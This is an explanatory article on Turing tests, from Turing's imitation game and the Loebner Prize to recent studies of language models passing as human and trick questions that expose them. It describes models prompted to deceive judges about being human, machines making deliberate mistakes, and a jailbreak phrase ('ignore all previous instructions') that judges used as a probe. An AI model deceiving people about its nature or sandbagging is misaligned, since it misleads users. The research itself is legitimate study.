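# Turing tests for general intelligence with speech, trick questions, body language and physical tasks

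## The original Turing test and what it leaves out

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person exchanges typed messages with hidden participants and tries to tell which of them is a machine. A machine does well if the questioner cannot reliably tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game.

Other researchers have since proposed harder versions of the test, which use expert judges or require machines to speak, show facial expressions or handle objects. Whether these changes make it a better test of general intelligence depends partly on what the original measured and what Turing deliberately left out.

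### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

The game starts as a party game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to make C guess wrong. If C asks about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help C, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can insist on it too. Both type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter wired to another typewriter), so that their voices don't reveal who is who.

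A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), points out that the original game therefore sets the error rate the machine has to match. Turing's paper is less clear on whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or simply a human being. A later passage gives the woman's part to a man, and Copeland concludes from this and from Turing's radio talks that impersonating a woman was probably not the point.

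The interrogator, or judge, asks the questions and decides who is human. A witness (Turing's word) is anyone or anything being questioned. A confederate is a human witness, included so that the judge can compare the machine with a person. In a three-party test, which Turing described in 1950, the judge questions a human and a machine and tries to pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of these games in which the judge picks the machine instead, and guessing would produce 50%. In a two-party test, the judge questions a single witness and decides whether it is human. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, report from earlier trials that the three-party test is harder for machines.

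Turing thought the typed channel had the advantage of drawing a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh to make it more human. He also did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Witnesses may boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. Turing (1952) said in a BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think*, that the important thing was to separate the properties of a brain worth discussing from those that are not, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge.

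Turing's test covers intellectual rather than physical abilities, and he thought that question and answer could bring in nearly any field of human endeavour. In his examples, the questioner asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

### A forecast that became a pass mark

Later in the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

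This is a guess about the state of the art around 2000, not the test itself. A judge who is right 70% of the time still identifies the machine far more often than one guessing at random. Yet many later accounts misread the guess as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges in five minutes. Communications of the ACM, for example, calls 30% Turing's criterion.

Turing's later remarks make the confusion harder to excuse, though they do not give an exact pass mark either. In his 1952 broadcast, he said the machine must fool a considerable portion of a jury whose members are not experts on machines. He also said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

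### Resemblance and competence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have no agreed test for it. People often treat the Turing test as one because a typed conversation can range over almost any subject. Turing proposed the game decades before the term AGI came into use, as a criterion by which one might recognise a thinking machine, not as a definition. He said on the radio that he did not want to define thinking.

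In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he considers the objection that a judge could identify a machine because it is too accurate at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

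A machine may deliberately do worse at arithmetic to do better at the imitation game, because the game measures resemblance (whether a system seems human) rather than competence (whether it can do the task). The two often go together, because if a witness cannot follow a question about a sonnet, its incompetence reveals that it is a machine. They diverge on tasks where machines are better than people, and on tasks where judges would excuse a person for doing badly.

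Turing saw part of this difficulty. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Copeland therefore reads success in the game as arguably sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

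Some critics dispute even the claim that passing the test is sufficient for thinking. In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, which would pass but presumably not think. Copeland answers that such a table would be astronomically large. The example therefore refutes the test as a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every imaginable world, but not as a practical criterion in the actual world. That seems right as far as it goes, but in practice programs have fooled people without needing nearly so large a table.

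### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 the American businessman Hugh Loebner agreed to fund a yearly contest based on the test. According to the Loebner Prize home page, he pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's.

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organising committee thought that no program of the day could survive open questioning, so it limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Through a newspaper advertisement, it recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. They talked to six programs and two human confederates for about seven minutes each. Each judge then ranked the eight from least to most human and drew a line between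 those they took for computers and those they took for people.

The winner was Joseph Weintraub's program, which five of the ten judges took to be human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical replies did not seem out of place. Shieber compared it with PARRY, an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts from PARRY and from real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. In both cases the programmer had picked a character whom nobody expects to give sensible answers. Shieber added that computer experts could readily tell the contest's programs from its human participants.

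Three judges also made the opposite mistake and took Cynthia Clay, a human confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one thought no human would know that much, so her competence counted against her in a test of resemblance to humans.

*The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) describes the three levels the prize had by 1998. A bronze medal and $2,000 went each year to the most human-like entry, however poor it was in absolute terms. To win the silver medal and $25,000, a program had to fool half the judges in a typed test, with AI experts making up half the panel. The gold medal and $100,000 also required passing an audio-visual test, which Loebner added after critics called the typed test too shallow. The International Herald Tribune (2001) described the gold level as requiring the program to sound and look like a person.

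Nobody had yet worked out what the audio-visual test would consist of. Powers linked it to Stevan Harnad's proposed "Total Turing Test", which includes behaviour in the physical world, and suggested using "show and tell", as in kindergarten. The judges would hand each witness an object and discuss it with them. Powers wanted to avoid testing eyesight or hearing, because some intelligent people would fail. In show and tell, a deaf person given a musical instrument can still explain what it is for.

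The problem never became urgent. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the annual contest for the fourth time in a row. By the time of a later blog post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the contest had stopped, and no one had won even the silver medal.

### Eugene Goostman and the search for replacements

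The result that did most to discredit the typed test came from three-party tests that Warwick and Shah ran at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, with 30 judges and five programs. Each judge talked to each program once for five minutes, alongside a different human each time. One program, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. It dodged questions, made occasional spelling mistakes and kept asking judges where they came from and what they did for a living. Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine. The organisers took 30% as Turing's pass mark and announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

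The 33% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes judges who were unsure. Judges could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure", and Warwick and Shah's judge-by-judge account shows that six of the ten called Eugene human while four were unsure. Four of those six also called the real human a human, although the organisers had told them that exactly one witness was a machine. Only two of the 30 judges mistook Eugene for the human and the human for the machine, which is the mistake that counts in Turing's game. A looser count gives 43% by adding three judges who identified Eugene as a machine but were wrong or unsure about the human. The confederates were also told only to be themselves, whereas Turing's player B tries to help the interrogator.

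Proudfoot denies that Goostman passed, but does not consider the persona cheating. Turing had said that the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man, and Proudfoot takes this to include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture. If that reading is correct, Goostman's evasions were allowed, and the problem lies in the short conversations and the borrowed pass mark, or else in the game itself.

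Many AI researchers faulted the test itself. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, called it highly gameable in its usual form and arguably an exercise in deception. Their collection of articles came mostly out of a January 2015 workshop in Austin, Texas, held to design successors to the test. The organisers believed that no single test could measure intelligence, so they planned a set of contests called the "Turing Championships". Proposals included school science exams, puzzles that need common sense to resolve, questions about films and podcasts, and building something from a bag of parts. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* describes an "IKEA Challenge", in which a robot reads assembly instructions and holds a piece in place while a human teammate turns the screw.

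Most of these proposals don't require a machine to pass as human. It only has to do the task, such as sitting a science exam or helping to put up a shelf. One proposal instead demands a closer resemblance to humans than Turing did. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and Ethan Meyers wanted machines to match human behaviour in a way consistent with human physiology.

### What typed chat cannot show

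Large language models have since passed typed versions of the test, which has given new interest to what typing hides. Turing did not think the hidden part worthless for building intelligent machines. His paper closes by suggesting two routes, one through abstract activities such as chess and one that gives a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaches it English, and he recommended trying both. He kept the following out of the test all the same:

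- Voice. A judge reading text cannot hear tone, accent or hesitation, or find out how a witness copes with interruption.
- Facial expression and gaze, both the witness's own and its ability to read the judge's. A typed claim to be amused is only a claim.
- Movement, including gesture, posture and the way a body keeps time with a conversation.
- Action on objects. A witness can describe how to fill a coal scuttle, but the judge has no way to ask it to go and fill one.

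## What passing a typed Turing test now shows

The best evidence that a machine can pass Turing's three-party test comes from a University of California, San Diego study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. GPT-4.5 was a large language model from OpenAI, a system that learned to write from vast amounts of text. Jones and Bergen circulated their first results in 2025 and published the full study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. Newer systems have superseded every model they tested, and OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 before their last experiment.

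### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Each judge had a split screen with two chat windows, one for a human witness and one for an AI. The judge wrote first in both windows, the players took turns, and no message could exceed 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The players were 126 San Diego undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. This gave 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages, so a typical judge asked each witness only about four questions.

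Jones and Bergen tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check whether the judges were guessing at random. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games, and a 50% win rate would not have shown that a model could pass as human.

Jones and Bergen gave each language model written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation started. In the "no-persona" prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules of the game, a description of the interface and some recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this character after trying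 five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. Their software also delayed each reply according to the length of the messages, so that speed would not reveal the machine.

The table gives the win rates, including those from a later experiment with 15-minute games.

| Witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
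| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific judges. Jones and Bergen think this may be because the undergraduates could ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch. Even so, the undergraduates chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time.

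### The statistics of a pass

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges cannot reliably pick out the human, which in practice means its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A pass can therefore be either of two quite different results, a win rate not significantly different from 50% or one significantly above it.

Among the Prolific judges, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 of 147 games. If every judge had tossed a coin, it would have won 73.5 games on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 147 × ½ × ½). The actual count is about six standard deviations higher, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

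LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%. The standard error is the square root of 0.454 × 0.546 / 108, or about 0.048, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is about 36% to 55%. The win rate is therefore not significantly below 50%, but the 108 games are also consistent with a true rate of 40%, at which judges would catch the machine in three games out of five.

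If a machine passes by not scoring significantly below chance, passing gets easier as the experiment gets smaller. A machine that won two games out of ten would not be significantly below chance on a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. It would be better to fix a margin in advance, say 45% to 55%, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the machine's win rate to fall inside it. That would take about 385 games even if the machine won exactly half of them. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges could detect a crude program, but not that the experiment could have detected a subtle difference.

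Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were responding to some difference between it and the real people. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time, which means the machine was not quite indistinguishable from a human. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a machine could be more convincing than most people just as it could write better poetry than most. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been playing a slang-using 19-year-old. This seems a fair defence of the result as a win at Turing's game, where the machine only has to make the judge choose wrongly, but a weaker defence of the idea that the machine behaves as people do.

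### Longer games and a contrary result

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to test whether judges would do better with more than five minutes. It had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. Even with the extra time, judges did not reliably identify the language models. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games and LLaMa won 84 of 151, while ELIZA won 16 of 95.

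Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got nearly the opposite result. Judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. In each game, played at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, a judge sat in a room with two laptops, one connected to a human in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The judge chatted for as long as they liked, then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". The researchers excluded anyone from computer science or philosophy, following Turing's preference for non-expert judges.

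Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's man-and-woman game to set the benchmark. Judges got 16 of 37 games right (43%), which is not distinguishable from guessing. Turing's benchmark was therefore roughly the same as the 50% line in this study, and GPT-4-Turbo was far from both.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain why judges in Canterbury did so much better than judges in San Diego. The Canterbury judges took about 14 minutes on average to find the machine, and about 24 to tell the man from the woman. Temtsin and colleagues note that the machines in San Diego won by a smaller margin in 15-minute games than in five-minute ones, and ask whether still longer games would reverse the outcome.

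Time looks like a weak explanation, though. San Diego's longer games lasted about as long as the average Canterbury game, and those judges did no better than chance. The apparent decline between five and 15 minutes comes mostly from comparing GPT-4.5 with a different model, GPT-5. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, fell from 65% to 56% among Prolific judges, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In the Canterbury data, game length did not predict accuracy, and the judges who decided about the machine within five minutes were all correct. Temtsin and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with a seven-minute limit, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

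The prompt is a better candidate. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a Canterbury student who writes formally, in at most two sentences, rarely asks questions back and often makes grammatical mistakes. This is an odd character, very different from the slangy introvert who did well in San Diego. They also told the model to pause before each answer, which a language model cannot do by itself. If nothing else in the Canterbury software added a delay, the fast replies could have revealed that it was a machine.

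The model matters too, since GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the language models in the San Diego study. But age can't fully explain the gap, because ELIZA is about sixty years old and won 17% to 27% of its games, while GPT-4-Turbo won 3%. That suggests the judges were different. Each Canterbury judge played a single game in a supervised room after a practice session, while the San Diego judges played several games over the internet.

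The prompt and the setting seem likelier causes than the time allowed, but the two studies differ in so many ways that separating the causes would take another experiment, such as one that uses the San Diego persona in the Canterbury rooms. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models because progress has become incremental. That is hard to accept when later models have won most of their games elsewhere.

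### Who gets the credit for a persona

Persona prompting means writing a character for a model to play. In San Diego, it raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. It is therefore debatable whether credit for passing the test belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt.

Jones and Bergen think the model itself passed the test, even though it was given a prompt. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, by saying that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

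But the no-persona models also had instructions, including one to pass as human, but no guidance on how to do it. Bergen concedes roughly this in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. If the Turing test is supposed to measure intelligence, needing this guidance counts against the machine, because guessing what a stranger will find convincing is a large part of the player's task. If the worry is fraud, it hardly matters whether the model or a person thought of using slang, since anyone can copy a prompt.

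Temtsin and colleagues compare such personas to the boy that Eugene Goostman played. In an earlier two-party study, Jones, Bergen and colleagues had told GPT-4 to be young and "kind of sassy", to know little and to be bad at maths. The comparison is fair in that such a character excuses weak answers, but the results were far apart. Goostman won against only two of its 30 judges, while GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games.

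### Reading answers and asking questions

Most people who read AI-written text never get to question its author. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) mainly studied this situation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. The paper reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. It was published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026, after a preprint titled *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

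The researchers collected responses to six tasks from 636 people and 37 AI systems. The three language tasks were writing a caption for an image, answering a cue word with the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of an image, listing three things in it, and moving one's gaze across it. In most of the tests, a judge then saw one finished response and said whether it came from a human or an AI.

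Zhang and colleagues summarise the verdicts in a detectability score, which is the average of the share of human responses that judges call human and the share of AI responses that judges call AI. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Task | Human responses called human | AI responses called AI | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
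| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

All six scores are close to guessing, but some of the tasks gave judges very little evidence. A single word or colour reveals little about who or what chose it. In the eye-movement task, the researchers sometimes laid a recorded gaze path over the wrong image, and judges still did no better than 50%. A machine can pass such a test simply because the judges don't know what a human response looks like.

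Judges did far better when they could ask the questions. In a live three-party version on a phone app, each judge questioned a human and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question, saying it was an AI program. It also handled personal questions poorly and technical jargon with suspicious ease, and its replies differed in length and timing from those of people typing on phones.

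The refusals reflect the rules that developers give a commercial chatbot more than its ability to converse. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 188 more games using Meta's Llama-3-70B with its safeguards switched off. This time judges made mistakes, but fewer as the conversations grew longer, up to eight exchanges. This result gives some support to Temtsin and colleagues' worry about short games, although Jones and Bergen found no such improvement between five and 15 minutes.

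The study also tested simple classifiers as judges. Trained on examples of human and AI responses, they beat the human judges on captions and word associations. In conversation, they were given only one sentence at a time, but still identified AI-written text more often than people who had read the whole exchange. Much of this advantage came from having more training examples. When the researchers gave the classifiers only as many examples as the human judges had received, people did better on captions and equally well on conversation.

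Chatbots can be much worse judges than these classifiers. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. Whether an AI is "indistinguishable" from a human evidently depends on who is judging and what practice they have had.

Zhang and colleagues also directly compared models' competence with their ability to imitate people. Standard caption scores measure how closely a machine's caption matches captions written by people. A model called GIT scored higher on these than one called BLIP, yet judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. Across models, caption scores were only weakly related to success at imitation. This weakens the case for treating a Turing test as a summary of general ability, although captioning is a much narrower task than open conversation.

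### Imitating one particular person

With a persona prompt, the machine plays an invented person whom the judge has never met. In *Who are you?* (November 2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues made the task harder by asking a machine to pass as a specific person in front of that person's friends. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats with an impersonator and with the "target", someone the judge knows, who behaves normally. The judge has up to ten minutes to decide which one is the target.

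People found the game difficult. In 30 rounds among groups of three acquaintances, judges picked the right person 17 times.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, and gave it his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software also searched 434,085 messages from ten years of his chats and added the 50 most relevant extracts to the prompt.

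In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges chose the system seven times. In another 20 rounds, it competed with the author himself and won seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95% interval for the system's win rate against the author runs from about 18% to 57%, so it would have passed under the "not significantly below 50%" rule despite losing 13 of 20 rounds. Wellyanto and colleagues sensibly do not claim that it passed, and they treat both figures as suggestive. They also had no weak comparison system, like ELIZA, to show that judges could detect a poor impersonator.

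The game was easier for the machine than it sounds. The judges did not know that an AI was playing, and 14 of the 20 participants said afterwards they had not suspected it. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules barred off-topic personal questions, which would have settled many rounds immediately.

The study mainly adds examples of how imitation fails when the judge knows the person being imitated. The system copied the author's style but overdid it. Judges noticed too many emojis, three messages built around the same "Yo bruh", and a favourite phrase used too early in the conversation. One judge called the player incompetent, got no reaction, and remarked that the real author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system had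 the same opportunity in the conversation but didn't use it.

Strangers in San Diego could not make checks like these, because there was no real person to compare with GPT-4.5's introvert persona. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related experiment in which current methods failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Passing as a human is evidently much easier than passing as a particular person, even with ten years of that person's messages to draw on.

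### What the judges were looking for

Judges rarely asked the kinds of questions in Turing's examples. Jones and Bergen sorted their five-minute games by what judges did, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because the models' training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind.

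The most common reasons judges gave for their verdicts, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions, and many judges relied on just a feeling.

Judges did consider knowledge, but they often took it as a sign that a witness was a machine. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human because it did not know something. At the first Loebner contest, some judges mistook Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew so much. Similarly, ELIZA won some of its games because judges thought an AI would be more capable and less sarcastic or rude.

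Jones and Bergen deny that the language models won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that slang and typos would not be enough in a three-party test, where the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the other chat window. This argument is only partly convincing, because if judges decide largely on style, a machine with the right style can beat a thoughtful human with the wrong one. But ELIZA's failures show that a machine also has to follow the conversation and answer sensibly, so the test still requires some competence with language.

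Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely, how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human and differs from the judge's idea of an AI. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would rather than by showing how much they knew. In 1950, intelligence may have been the hard part of seeming human. Now that computers are better than most people at arithmetic and chess, a judge learns little from a correct answer and looks for other signs that a witness is human.

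If this is right, win rates will change as people's expectations do, even when the machines stay the same. Judges may learn that chatbots can be rude and make typos, and stop treating these as signs of a human. There is little evidence of this so far. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at identifying the machine. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, but those judges' accuracy barely improved.

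## Trick questions and expert judges

The San Diego judges mostly made small talk, so some of GPT-4.5's wins may be due to easy questions. Researchers can make the test harder while keeping Turing's typed format by changing what the judges ask, or by recruiting judges who know where AI systems go wrong. People proposed both changes long before GPT-4.5, and AI systems can now handle some of the questions they recommended.

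### Four kinds of trick question

A trick question has an obvious answer that is wrong, or rests on a false assumption, yet an attentive person handles it easily. The last condition rules out questions that are merely hard. If a judge asks for a proof in number theory, most confederates will fail and a current model may well succeed. The ideal trick question is one that every confederate gets right. Judges and test designers have used four main kinds:

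- A pronoun puzzle asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar doesn't settle it. In "The ladder did not reach the roof because it was too short", the ladder was too short. Change "short" to "high" and the pronoun refers to the roof.
- A false-assumption question takes for granted something that never happened, such as "Why did the Beatles break up again after their 1985 reunion tour?" An attentive person replies that there was no such tour.
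- An altered riddle resembles a famous puzzle but has a different answer. "I have a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. How do I measure exactly three litres?" The familiar version asks for four litres and takes several rounds of pouring. Here it is enough to fill the smaller jug.
- An absurd remark calls for a human reaction. The judge types "My left shoe has been voting against me all week" and waits. A person might laugh, play along or ask what the judge is talking about, while a chatbot trained to be helpful might offer advice about footwear.

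The first three kinds have correct answers, so they test competence, at least in a small way. An absurd remark tests resemblance, because it has no correct answer and the judge can only compare the reply with what a person would say.

Researchers call the pronoun puzzles Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used one in 1972. Each schema comes in two versions that differ by a word or two, and the change reverses the answer, so a program can't succeed by always choosing the nearer noun. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. Chatbots at the Loebner contests had relied on jokes and evasions, and he wanted a test where these wouldn't help. At a public competition in 2016, the best program got 58% right. By 2019 language models were scoring about 90% on the standard collection, so the schemas were no longer much use for identifying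 machines.

Any published type of trick question may also stop working, because developers can train their models on it. Expert judges would need new questions, or at least current knowledge of which old ones still work.

### How models score on trick questions

SimpleBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says on its *SimpleBench* page that the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and that every model answers the full set five times. Guessing would score about 17%, and nine people without specialist training averaged 83.7%.

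OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the table with 76.4%, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the table made by the browser company Tabbit on 8 September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average.

That lead is too small to mean much. The nine people answered 25 questions each, and those 225 answers give their average score a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 89%. Differences among the nine people would widen the interval further. A safer conclusion is that the best models now do about as well as people on these questions, after scoring half as well two years earlier. The format also gives the models help that a judge would not. The right answer is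 always among the choices, and the standard prompt tells the model to choose "the most realistic answer", which hints that common sense matters more than calculation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 136 simple questions, each in four versions. Some were text only and others included an image. The researchers kept a question only if a 2026 model had got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people had got it right.

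OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. People answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, and that figure overstates their accuracy because the researchers had already removed every question that two or more of the four people missed. If answers were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer 50 such questions without a mistake about one time in three, and a typical person less than one time in a hundred. A judge who assumed that the witness with more mistakes was the machine would usually be wrong.

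The models looked less reliable when Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each. The estimate was 92.4% of the questions for GPT-6.2 Astra and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. There is no matching figure for people because they answered each question only once.

Most of the remaining mistakes would not help a judge in a typed test. An AI model that sorted the wrong answers classified about 73% as misreadings of an image and another 8% as solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. That 8% is about 440 of the 58,752 total answers. The failure rate must be higher on the questions that contained such a trap, since only some did, but a judge using altered riddles could no longer count on quickly identifying the strongest models as machines.

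### The questions that caught machines

Judges in a live conversation can also try remarks that have no correct answer. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the first report on the pair's San Diego games, compared how often judges were right with different approaches. Judges were right most often when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". They were right least often when they asked about the weather or human experiences.

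Questions about the weather fail because the judge usually can't check the answer, and the software had given each model a city and the local time, which is enough for it to invent a plausible one. In 19% of games, judges asked outright whether the witness was human, but a machine told to pass as human can say yes as easily as a person can.

The evidence that odd remarks help judges is suggestive at best. Few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, since Jones and Bergen did not assign approaches at random. Jones and Bergen suggest teaching the more successful techniques to new judges, which would properly test whether the techniques themselves help.

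The persona also gave GPT-4.5 some protection against factual trick questions. Its prompt described a 19-year-old who doesn't know much about the world, doesn't pretend to, and mostly replies in fewer than five words. If a judge asks about the Beatles' reunion tour, the model can type "idk" without arousing suspicion. The same answer would look more suspicious in the fortieth exchange than in the fourth, especially if the human in the other window was answering properly. This is a reason to combine trick questions with longer tests and with confederates who are trying to help the judge.

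### French's objection

An odd remark may expose a machine because people learn to react to such remarks by growing up among other people. The cognitive scientist Robert French thought such questions revealed a flaw in the whole test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagined a judge who asks about associations that people hold without being aware of them. The judge might ask witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or a pile of dry leaves as a hiding place. The judge puts the same questions to a sample of people beforehand, then picks as the human the witness whose ratings are closer to theirs.

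Such ratings come from years of hearing words and handling things, not from reasoning, so French concluded that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as people do. He compared the Turing test to a test of flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders agree that something flies if they can't tell it from a seagull, so an aeroplane fails.

Turing did not make winning the game a requirement for thinking, so one reply to French is that an intelligent machine that fails a question about Flugblogs is not a counterexample to Turing's claim. This reply defends the philosophical claim, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the test to find out when AGI arrives, because a test that intelligent machines fail could give a date many years too late.

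Jack Copeland made the narrower reply that some of French's questions depend on timing how quickly a witness recognises a word after seeing a related one, while Turing's judge receives only typed answers. This rules out the timed questions but not the ones that ask the witness for ratings.

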